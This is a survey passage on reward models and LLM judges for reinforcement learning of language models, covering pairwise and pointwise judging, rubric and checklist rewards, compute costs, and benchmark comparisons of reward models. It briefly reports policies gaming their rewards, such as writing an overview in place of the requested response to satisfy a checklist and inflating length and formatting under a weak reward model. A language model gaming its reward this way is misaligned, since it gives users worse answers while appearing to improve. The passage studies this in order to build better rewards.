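With an LLM judge, developers can change what counts as a good response by editing the instructions, without collecting new comparisons. However, a pointwise judge scores each response without seeing the others in its group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to give well-calibrated scores within a group. As a result, small differences between responses can disappear from the scores. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pointwise judges gave both responses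 in a pair the same score. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 25% of pairs before it was trained as a judge and on 9% afterward.

### Pairwise judges

A pairwise judge compares two responses directly, so it can detect small differences without applying a fixed standard. For GRPO, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of responses in the group. Each response's reward was its win rate, the share of the other responses it beat.

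A group of G responses contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of G. Four responses make 6 pairs, and sixteen make 120. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues' training took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one.

If every comparison has one winner, the average win rate in a group is always one half, however good the responses are. The average training reward therefore can't show whether the policy is improving, so Liu and colleagues tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's. Win rates also count a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

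Swapping the order of the two responses changed the verdict of Whitehouse and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge on 37% of pairs in one test, and that of their 70-billion-parameter judge on 22%. Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, reduces this position bias but doubles the number of judgments.

### Cheaper ways to compare responses

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) randomly picks one response from the group as a reference and compares the others only with it. A response gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and the algorithm uses these values directly as advantages. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that the number of judge calls therefore grows in proportion to the group size rather than to its square.

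The signal that takes less compute is noisier. If a response's true win rate in the group is w, its expected reward over all possible references is 2w − 1, so the method is right on average. In any one step, though, the rewards depend heavily on which response becomes the reference. If it is the best in the group, every other response gets −1, including the second-best. Jia and colleagues therefore skip a prompt when too many verdicts are the same, which with their settings and 16 responses means 13 or more.

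In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the policy writes 16 responses, and the judge compares each one with the next and the last with the first. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which helps offset position bias.

NVIDIA's judge compares two responses at a time. It gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's base reward, before adjustments for length, is the average of its helpfulness scores from two comparisons. If both responses in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the ranking is used to break the tie: the first response gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. For example, two responses that both score 4, with a ranking of 2, end up with 5.5 and 2.5,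 a larger gap than if their helpfulness scores had differed by one point. A response's reward also depends somewhat on the responses it is compared with, because the judge may score it differently beside an excellent response than beside a poor one.

Another option is a knockout tournament, which needs roughly n log n comparisons for n responses, according to *IRPM* (2026). The tournaments in *Tournament-GRPO* used 21 judge calls per prompt instead of the 28 needed to compare all pairs, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. Time fell almost in proportion to the number of calls, which suggests that judging took up most of the training time.

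### Reasoning judges

Both pointwise and pairwise judges can write their reasoning before giving a verdict. This lets a judge count words, draft its own answer for comparison or recheck a claim. But the reasoning affects training only through the verdict, so if a judge finds three flaws and then gives a 6, the policy receives only the 6.

One way to train such a judge is to have it imitate explanations written by people. When Wang and colleagues trained their pairwise judge on annotators' written justifications, it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 when they trained it only to name the winner. They caution that their dataset of free-form explanations was small.

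More recent methods train the judge itself with reinforcement learning. A program can easily check whether the judge picked the response labelled better, even when the responses are stories whose quality no program can check. The judge writes several analyses of the same pair, and GRPO makes the ones that led to the right verdict more likely.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge to pick the better of two responses, using 22,000 synthetic pairs and no human labels. For everyday requests, they had a model alter the instruction and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse response to the original. For mathematics problems, the worse response was one with a wrong answer. The judge received 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In a variant meant to reduce position bias, it received the point only if it was correct with the responses in both orders. They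 also used the same pairs to train a pointwise judge, which scores each response separately, by rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write reference answers and recheck the responses.

The quality of these labels depends on the method that produced them. A judge trained to spot answers to an altered instruction gets a lot of training in detecting responses that don't address the prompt, but less in choosing between two stories that both follow it.

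Liu and colleagues had their judges imitate the gold evaluator first. They trained the judges on its reasoning and scores, then used GRPO with a reward of

1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where ŝ is the judge's score, s is the gold evaluator's score and 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. An invalid score earned −1. The reinforcement learning mostly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs had faults such as endless repetition, and afterward less than 1% did.

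Jia and colleagues' judge for Chinese creative writing first writes principles suited to the prompt and the two responses, then a critique, and finally a score from 0 to 10 for each response. They first trained it on 1,000 examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders. The next stage used about 10,000 human comparisons and gave full reward only when the better response scored at least 2 points higher. They skipped pairs that the judge always got right or always got wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from them. Eventually they were discarding over 95% of the pairs, and training became so slow that they stopped early.

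NVIDIA trained a much larger judge, with 235 billion parameters, mainly on human preference data. During training, the judge's reward falls with every point of error in its two helpfulness scores and its ranking, so it learns which response is better and by how much.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric or checklist splits the overall judgment into separate criteria. In Lambert's example, a user asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and looser principles, such as using engaging language.

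A language model usually writes the rubric, because each training prompt needs its own. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of doing this. In the first, a model read only the instruction and turned it into yes-or-no questions. In the second, it also read responses of varying quality and listed the ways a response could fail. The researchers examined 50 instructions by hand and preferred the checklist based on failures for 56% of them and the other for 38%. They then used the second method to write checklists for 130,000 real user requests, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item.

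The policy can still exploit what a checklist leaves out. In early experiments, some policies wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response directly address the request and suit its context.

An LLM judge then grades each item. In the same work, it gave a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 samples. Others ask for a yes or no and calculate

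D = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which is positive when yes is more likely. They can use D itself, convert it back into a probability, or reduce it to 1 or 0.

According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the reward is usually the weighted sum of the items divided by the total of the positive weights, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Items that describe behavior to avoid can have negative weights. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a fourth has a weight of −2 for padding. A response that meets the first two criteria but contains padding scores (5 + 3 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Another option is to show the judge the whole checklist and ask for a single score, which leaves the weighing to the judge.

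In a weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. For the museum request, suppose the five-artifact rule has a weight of 5 and each of five style principles has a weight of 2. A response with only four artifacts that meets all five style principles scores 10/15, or 0.67. A response with all five artifacts that meets only two of the principles scores 9/15, or 0.60, even though it did what the user asked.

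*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with a gate. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them, and otherwise it is the weighted sum. But if every response in the group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and GRPO can't favor the one that came closest.

A weighted sum also treats related criteria as independent. If a response invents an artifact, it may still earn credit under another criterion for describing the artifact's history. To address this, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies between criteria and uses it to calculate the reward.

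### Equal weights do not mean equal influence

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with the same weight can affect the reward very differently. For example, D might average 10 for responses that include five artifacts and −10 for those that don't, but only 1 for engaging writing and −1 for dull writing. With equal weights, including the five artifacts would then change the reward ten times as much as making the writing engaging. The paper calls the gap between a criterion's two averages its reward gain, and the criterion's influence is its weight times this gain. With the language model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gain averaged 22 and varied widely between criteria.

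Fan and colleagues rescaled every criterion to make the gaps equal, using the true labels to measure them. On one dataset, this lowered the share of groups that the rewards ranked correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. A group counted as correct only if every response that met more criteria ranked above every response that met fewer. Rescaling hurt partly because the judge is often unsure about criteria with small gaps, so stretching their scores also magnifies noise.

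Replacing D with 1 or 0 worked much worse, putting only 31.4% of groups in the right order because it created so many ties. Fan and colleagues' own method keeps the scores continuous. For each group, it estimates a typical low and a typical high score and limits scores to that range, so no single criterion can dominate.

A rubric works best when someone can say in advance what a good response must contain. The item grades also show developers where a response failed, although GRPO receives only the total. A story may pass every item and still be lifeless, and it gets no credit for a good idea that the rubric's writer didn't expect.

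### Adding code checks

A verifier program is better than an LLM judge at tasks such as counting letters or finding a keyword. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* uses both. When a program can test a checklist item exactly, a language model writes that program. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the item's score is the average of that number and the judge's score.

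A response that fails the program's check can therefore get at most 50 on that item, while one that passes gets at least 50. The judge's score determines where the response falls within its range. A response that fails the check but gets a 90 from the judge still earns 45 for that item, and high scores on other items can make up for the lost points.

NVIDIA keeps most of these checks separate by using different prompts for different rewards. Code checks the responses to 46,000 instruction-following tasks, while an LLM judge grades another 3,000 with subtler instructions that run over several turns. NVIDIA trains general chat in its own stage with the pairwise judge, and runs the stage with checkable tasks before and after it.

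Code checks test specific requirements exactly but ignore the rest of the response. In another 9,000 of NVIDIA's tasks, the policy summarizes a document in a specified data format and earns the reward if the format is exactly right, whether or not the summary is accurate.

### The same four responses under different rewards

Suppose a prompt asks for a story of at most 300 words that ends with a question. The policy writes four stories, labeled A to D from best to worst, and all meet both requirements. The table shows possible rewards under several designs and the advantages GRPO calculates from them.

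| Reward | A | B | C | D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Pointwise judge, expected score | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 1.04, 0.69, −0.17, −1.55 |
| Pointwise judge, whole numbers | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Pairwise judge, win rate | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Checklist of the two requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

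The scalar reward model puts B and C exactly at the group's average, so neither affects the update. The pairwise judge has to choose between them, so the policy becomes more likely to write stories like B and less likely to write stories like C. If B is better, this is useful information that the scalar scores lack. If the two are equally good, the judge's choice is arbitrary but still creates a difference of 0.9 in advantage.

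A complete ranking of four responses always gives the same four pairwise advantages, whether the stories are nearly identical or very different. The pointwise judge's expected scores preserve more of the distance between responses. Here, B scores close to A, and D scores well below the rest. Rounding the scores to whole numbers removes the difference between A and B and exaggerates the one between B and C.

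The policy learns nothing from the checklist on this prompt, because all four stories pass. If D ran over the word limit, its advantage would be −1.73 and the other three would each get 0.58. These advantages would be the same whether the word limit had a weight of 1 or 100, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Item weights only matter when the responses in a group differ on more than one item.

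### Computing cost

A scalar reward model is the cheapest design to run. Wang and colleagues put its cost at about that of generating one token, whereas a judge that explains its choice may generate hundreds. The number of calls matters as well. For a group of 16 responses, the main schemes need:

| Scheme | Judge calls per prompt |
|---|---|
| One score per response | 16 |
| Comparison with a random reference | 15 |
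| NVIDIA's circular comparison | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 |
| Ten-item checklist, one call per item | 160 |

Reasoning multiplies the number of tokens a judge generates per call. Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning, so comparing all 120 pairs once would take about 60,000 tokens per prompt. Their pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 tokens per response, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 tokens for the whole group of responses. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to reason at three levels of effort, with average lengths of 43, 200 and 982 tokens from lowest to highest.

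Grading with a reasoning judge can take as much compute as training the policy. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or nearly 7,700 GPU-hours in total. NVIDIA's judge has more than seven times as many parameters as the policy it grades.

Checklists can require a lot of computation even without long reasoning. Sampling 25 scores for each of ten items takes 250 scores per response. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* identifies the judge as the main computing bottleneck. To limit the computation, the paper generates and grades only two responses per prompt, all before training begins. It then keeps the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and trains on them with DPO, which takes about three hours on eight processors. The saved grades can be reused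 for another training run, but they cover only the starting model's responses, whereas GRPO needs new grades at every step as the policy changes.

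## How far do scores move when only the reward model is replaced?

To measure a reward model's effect, researchers train copies of one policy against different reward models and keep everything else the same. *EnGRICH* (2026) lists the requirements: the same training prompts, starting policy, optimization settings and generation budget, and benchmark judges that are independent of the reward models. Such experiments are uncommon because each reward model needs its own training run. The effects they find range from too small to measure to over 40 points on WildBench.

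### Three scalar reward models, one Llama policy

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated their GRPO training of Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the Skywork V1 reward model with either its successor, Skywork V2, or ArmoRM, which is popular in alignment research. All three are scalar reward models with about 8 billion parameters. With each, they trained one policy that responds directly and one that reasons first. The starting scores are from just before reinforcement learning. MMLU-Redux, in the last column, has 5,700 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

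| Policy and reward model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | Creative Writing v3 | IFBench | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, start | −10.6 | 26.8 | 5.1 | 75.2 | 15.6 | 59.7 |
| Direct, ArmoRM | −10.2 | 30.9 | 5.8 | 71.2 | 15.0 | 58.9 |
| Direct, Skywork V1 | 33.2 | 46.7 | 16.3 | 84.2 | 17.7 | 61.2 |
| Direct, Skywork V2 | 32.6 | 47.8 | 18.8 | 82.2 | 19.4 | 55.6 |
| Reasoning, start | −1.6 | 29.7 | 6.5 | 75.1 | 17.0 | 61.1 |
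| Reasoning, ArmoRM | −5.9 | 43.3 | 6.9 | 63.3 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| Reasoning, Skywork V1 | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 80.9 | 15.6 | 61.7 |
| Reasoning, Skywork V2 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 22.8 | 80.4 | 19.7 | 47.7 |

Replacing ArmoRM with Skywork V1 raised the direct policy's average on the three chat benchmarks by 23.3 points, from 8.8 to 32.1. Training against ArmoRM barely changed the policy's WildBench score and lowered its creative-writing score by 4 points, while the same training against Skywork V1 raised those scores by 43.8 and 9 points. Adding reasoning, the paper's main subject, raised the Skywork V1 average by only 3.3 points.

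The two Skywork models are much harder to rank. With V2, the direct policy scored 0.6 points lower on WildBench, 2.5 higher on Arena-Hard and 2 lower on creative writing. The reasoning policy scored 6.9 points higher on Arena-Hard, well outside the benchmark's margin of error, but again slightly lower on creative writing. Bhaskar and colleagues report one run for each configuration, so chance in training may explain some of these differences.

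Replacing a reward model can also change the scale of the rewards. If the training code only subtracts the group's mean, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' outline of GRPO, a reward model whose scores vary little will have less influence relative to the KL penalty. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) avoids this problem by normalizing rewards in every batch, and its main comparison averages three runs with different random seeds. A weak training signal would not fully explain the ArmoRM results, however, because the policies trained with it did change. The reasoning policy gained 13.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 11.8 on creative writing.

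### Do strong reward models protect other skills?

A stronger reward model did not always preserve MMLU-Redux scores better than a weaker one. Skywork V1 preserved them, but V2, which Bhaskar and colleagues consider stronger, lowered them by 4.1 points for the direct policy and 13.4 for the reasoning policy. ArmoRM, the weakest of the three, lowered them by only 0.8 and 6.5 points. On a test with 5,700 questions, sampling error would rarely produce a difference of more than about 2 points. The scores therefore don't support, as a general rule, the researchers' conclusion that a strong reward model can improve a policy's chat scores without lowering its results on other benchmarks, while a weaker one causes drops.

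Even training against Skywork V1 did not always preserve the MMLU-Redux score. When Bhaskar and colleagues switched to training prompts from UltraFeedback, the reasoning policy scored 50.7 instead of 61.7. When they instead used GPT-4.1 mini to write the examples for the earlier fine-tuning stage, training against V1 lowered the reasoning policy's score from 68.2 to 56.3. The score therefore seems to depend on the whole training setup, so one run per reward model can't show how much of a drop the reward model caused.

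The reasoning policy trained against V2 improved from 30.5 to 33.7 on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, so it probably didn't forget the facts. A change in how it works through or presents multiple-choice answers seems more likely, but the benchmark scores alone can't confirm this.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

The scores above come mostly from LLM judges. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) used human votes instead, which is still unusual because thousands of people must compare the trained policies. The study chose nine popular general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench and trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each one.

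The training set had 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from mathematics and general-knowledge datasets. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored all of them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one, and the rejected one came from a lower rank, chosen at random but kept the same for every reward model. Frick and colleagues then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs with ordinary DPO.

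The nine policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three Llama models without this training. Each model took part in about 2,000 comparisons. The last column of the table shows how often each reward model agreed with human voters on a separate set of response pairs, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Arena score | 95% interval | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
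| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 1228 | 1218–1238 | – |
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1% |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6% |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – |
| Skywork-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4% |
| Skywork-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6% |
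| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3% |

Arena scores work like chess ratings. A lead of D points corresponds to a win probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The best and worst trained policies are 44 points apart, so people would prefer the best one's response about 56% of the time. The best policy leads the starting model by 38 points, which corresponds to about 55%. The untrained 70B Llama, which is almost nine times as large as the starting model, leads it by only 50 points, so training with the best reward model closed about three-quarters of that gap.

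Most neighboring scores in the table are too close to tell apart. Each interval extends about 10 points either way, so two scores must differ by about 14 points to be clearly different. By that standard, Athene-70B is better than ArmoRM but not clearly better than Athene-8B or InternLM2-7B. Four of the nine reward models clearly improved the starting model. The other five produced no clear change in the votes, including ArmoRM, whose policy gained 11 points.

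Style accounts for little of the difference in scores. After Frick and colleagues adjusted for length and markdown, the gap between the best and worst policies shrank from 44 points to 39, and the same four reward models stayed at the top.

In Frick and colleagues' experiment, ArmoRM finished 13 points above Skywork-8B, but in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment it finished far behind. The 13-point difference is borderline, and Frick and colleagues probably used an earlier release of the Skywork model. They also trained with DPO on fixed responses and measured human preferences instead of an LLM judge's. Any of these could have changed the order, so other developers can't rely on the ranking from either experiment.

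### Which offline tests predicted the votes?

Training nine policies and collecting votes is expensive, so Frick and colleagues also built a cheaper test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict the results. It uses two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena users. The second is 2,555 prompts from tests such as MATH and IFEval, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as correct or incorrect.

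Simple accuracy on the human votes best predicted a reward model's value in training. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. A reward model's value in training was almost uncorrelated with how well its average scores ranked the 20 language models in the dataset.

Skywork-27B had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models, at 56.6%, but ranked the 20 models best. Averaging over thousands of prompts cancels many individual mistakes, so a reward model can often be wrong about single responses and still rank models well. DPO, though, learns from each pair separately. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to judge reward models for training and rank correlation to judge them for evaluating models.

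The researchers then asked whether a reward model's average or weakest result matters more. They divided the human votes into six overlapping categories: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, mathematics and pairs of similar responses. To make the categories comparable, they rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the reward models. Accuracy near the low end of a reward model's six results had a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena scores, stronger than that of its average or best result. They argue that this is because the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain during training.

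That explanation fits GRPO better than the method they used, which was DPO on fixed responses. With fixed responses, the policy can't search for new ways to exploit the reward model, although poor labels in one category can still teach it bad habits. There is also a counterexample among the program-checked tasks. InternLM2-7B chose the correct program over an incorrect one only 44% of the time, worse than guessing, but the policy trained with it ranked third.

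All these correlations are calculated from only nine policies. With so few, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, which is too wide to establish that 0.80 is better than 0.77. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and categories on the same nine results, which makes it more likely that at least one correlation is high by chance.

Calculated from the table, the correlation between overall accuracy and Arena score is 0.71 for all nine reward models but only 0.28 without the two Athene models. Several of the researchers helped build the Athene models. This doesn't undermine the Arena scores, because the voting was blind, but testing whether accuracy predicts Arena score requires more good reward models from other developers.

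RewardBench did worse, with a negative correlation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) lists RewardBench scores for five of the nine reward models, ranging from 89.4 to 93.1. The lowest-scoring, OffsetBias, produced the best policy of the five, while the two highest-scoring, Skywork-8B and Nemotron-4-340B, did not improve the starting model.

### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

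Nemotron-4-340B was the largest of the nine reward models but ranked last, and InternLM2-7B ranked well above InternLM2-20B. But reward models from different developers differ in training data as well as size. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of size by fine-tuning four Qwen2.5 models on the same human and synthetic comparisons. The resulting reward models scored 92.0 (7B), 93.2 (14B), 93.6 (32B) and 95.2 (72B) on RewardBench. The researchers then used each one to train AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a reasoning model already trained for mathematics and code, with GRPO.

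The policy trained against the 72B reward model scored highest on the original Arena-Hard with style control. The policy trained against the 7B model scored substantially higher without style control than with it. Its responses also grew longer as the reward rose, while the length of the 72B policy's responses was much more stable. This suggests that the smaller reward model over-rewarded length and formatting, so part of the policy's apparent progress was a change in style.

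Training against the 72B reward model instead of the 7B one also raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by about 3 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of about one problem, although the benchmark averages 64 attempts at each. On code, the choice of reward model changed scores by less than 1 point.

Keeping the training settings identical may have favored the largest reward model. Training against the 7B model tended to collapse early, and Wang, Lee and colleagues found ways to delay this. They averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which stops long responses from dominating the update. They also standardized the rewards in each group and passed them through a tanh function, so that no reward could fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The table shows the best result before collapse with each setup, all with a KL penalty:

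| Setup with the 7B reward model | Steps | Arena-Hard | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averaged over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Loss averaged within each response first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with limited rewards | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Better settings therefore partly offset the small reward model's disadvantage. The last change nearly doubled the number of useful steps, but only the score without style control rose. These differences are within the benchmark's margin of error, though they are consistent with the extra training improving style more than substance.

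The 72B reward model didn't need these extra techniques. When the researchers used it to train a different 8B policy, Arena-Hard reached 90.0 with them and 91.0 without. These scores can't be compared with the scores of around 50 in the table, because that policy already scored 70 before this training.

Style control's effect is also hard to compare between the two policies. Style control lowered the score by 5 points in the table's last row and by 1.7 points, from 91.0, for the 8B policy. In log-odds, these reductions are almost identical (0.20 and 0.19), because point differences shrink near the top of the scale. The smaller point reduction therefore does not clearly favor the 72B reward model, and the evidence that larger reward models reduce style effects comes from the experiment with a single policy.

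Larger reward models seem to work better than smaller ones when both are trained on the same data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for LLM judges, with gains continuing even when the judge is larger than the policy. But Frick and colleagues' results show that a much larger reward model can be the worse choice when the models come from different developers.

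### What determines the size of the effect?

The range of scores depends on which reward models a researcher includes. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiment, the direct policies' WildBench scores span 43.4 points if ArmoRM is included in the comparison and 0.6 if it is excluded. ArmoRM was a reasonable candidate because its RewardBench score was only 2.3 points below Skywork-8B's. But a developer choosing between two good reward models should expect a difference closer to the one between Skywork V1 and V2.

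An unusually strong candidate widens the range too. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares seven reward models for training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including two called POLAR that the paper introduces:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | WildBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 23.7 | 42.3 | −0.9 | 89.7 |
| InternLM2-7B | 48.6 | 45.3 | 19.9 | 91.0 |
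| Skywork-8B | 50.0 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 91.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 51.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 90.9 |
| Skywork-27B | 50.6 | 39.2 | 19.5 | 91.2 |
| WorldPM-72B | 41.2 | 38.8 | 13.7 | 90.3 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 50.2 | 52.6 | 23.7 | 92.1 |
| POLAR-7B | 72.3 | 62.0 | 37.1 | 92.9 |

The five existing reward models produced Arena-Hard scores within 8 points of each other. Adding the two POLAR models widens the range to almost 25 points.

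The training algorithm affects how far the reward model can move the policy. Bhaskar and colleagues trained the direct Llama policy against Skywork V1 with three algorithms, taking their DPO pairs from the starting model, as Frick and colleagues did. The policy's chat average rose from 7.1 to 19.3 with DPO, 25.2 with PPO and 32.1 with GRPO, so DPO produced about half of GRPO's gain. The IFEval score fell from 50.5 to 36.8 with GRPO but rose slightly, to 51.4, with DPO.

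This probably helps explain why Frick and colleagues found such small differences. Their best policy would beat their worst about 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, Bhaskar and colleagues' scores imply that the direct policy trained against Skywork V1 would beat the one trained against ArmoRM about 66% of the time on AlpacaEval 2 and 76% on Arena-Hard. The two experiments also used different prompts and judges, so the algorithm may not account for the whole gap between their results.

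Changing the algorithm can affect creative writing as much as changing the reward model. With PPO and Skywork V1, the direct policy's creative-writing score fell from 75.2 to 71.3, almost the same as with GRPO and ArmoRM. Skywork V1 had raised the score by 9 points in another setup.

The ranking of reward models can reverse from one benchmark to another. Among the five existing reward models in the POLAR comparison, InternLM2-20B was the best on WildBench and the worst on Arena-Hard. Training against each of the five raised AlpacaEval scores by at least 17 points, but training against four of them lowered Arena-Hard scores. The results partly agree with Frick and colleagues' study. The four reward models that appear in both rank the same way on Arena-Hard as in the human votes, apart from a tie for last place in the votes.

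Instruction-following scores changed least. FollowBench scores, which measure whether responses meet the constraints in a prompt, ranged from 90.3 to 92.9 across all seven reward models. Among Bhaskar and colleagues' direct policies, IFBench scores varied by 4.4 points, less than the roughly 6.5 needed for a clear difference. The same policies varied by 13 points on creative writing.

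## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict how well it trains a policy?

Development teams usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a static test, because training a policy against every candidate takes too much compute. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while training each of Liu and colleagues' policies took nearly 7,700 GPU-hours. Training is also a noisy way to compare reward models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the outcome also depends on the algorithm, the compute and many other settings.

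It is less clear whether measuring a reward model's test accuracy can replace training a policy with it. Frick and colleagues found an encouraging correlation of 0.77 between accuracy and human votes, but from only nine policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy had a weak positive link to policy performance and that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. In the Nemotron-Cascade experiments, Wang and colleagues concluded that a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking affected Arena-Hard results more than its RewardBench score did.

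### RewardBench 2

The original RewardBench had become too easy and reused prompts from benchmarks that developers also use to test policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced it with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. The prompts fall into six categories:

| Category | Prompts | What makes a response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors |
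| Precise instruction following | 160 | It meets a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should not fulfill |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the user's request and not a slightly different one |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers |

In the first five categories, the reward model has to score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. For a Ties prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", it should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and give correct answers, such as red and green, similar scores.

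Reward models score about 20 points lower on this test than on the original. The highest-scoring model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork V2, averaged 84.1 but got only 66.3 on precise instruction following. Most of the other top models scored between 35 and 55 in that category. No category tests creative writing. Some Focus prompts ask for a piece of writing, but the incorrect responses are off topic, so a reward model can do well without telling a good story from a dull one.

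Malik and colleagues first checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model does at best-of-n selection, which involves no policy training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example conversations, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, including IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the selected responses was 0.87, though it was lower for IFEval. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones answered so many prompts correctly that the choice among 16 hardly mattered.

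Seventeen of the reward models were then used to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The model's average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-n | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched but poor | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
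| Two trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The matched reward models were built from Tulu models and trained on comparisons that covered the kinds of prompt used in PPO. Among the nine good ones, a 19-point gap in RewardBench 2 scores had no visible effect on the policy. The best policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine. RewardBench 2 did identify the poor reward models, which the researchers had made by training on reversed preferences.

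These results give a correlation of 0.72 between RewardBench 2 and PPO scores across all 17 reward models. Without the three poor models, the correlation is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest test scores were the mismatched ones. Choosing the reward model with the highest test score would have produced a policy barely better than the starting policy.

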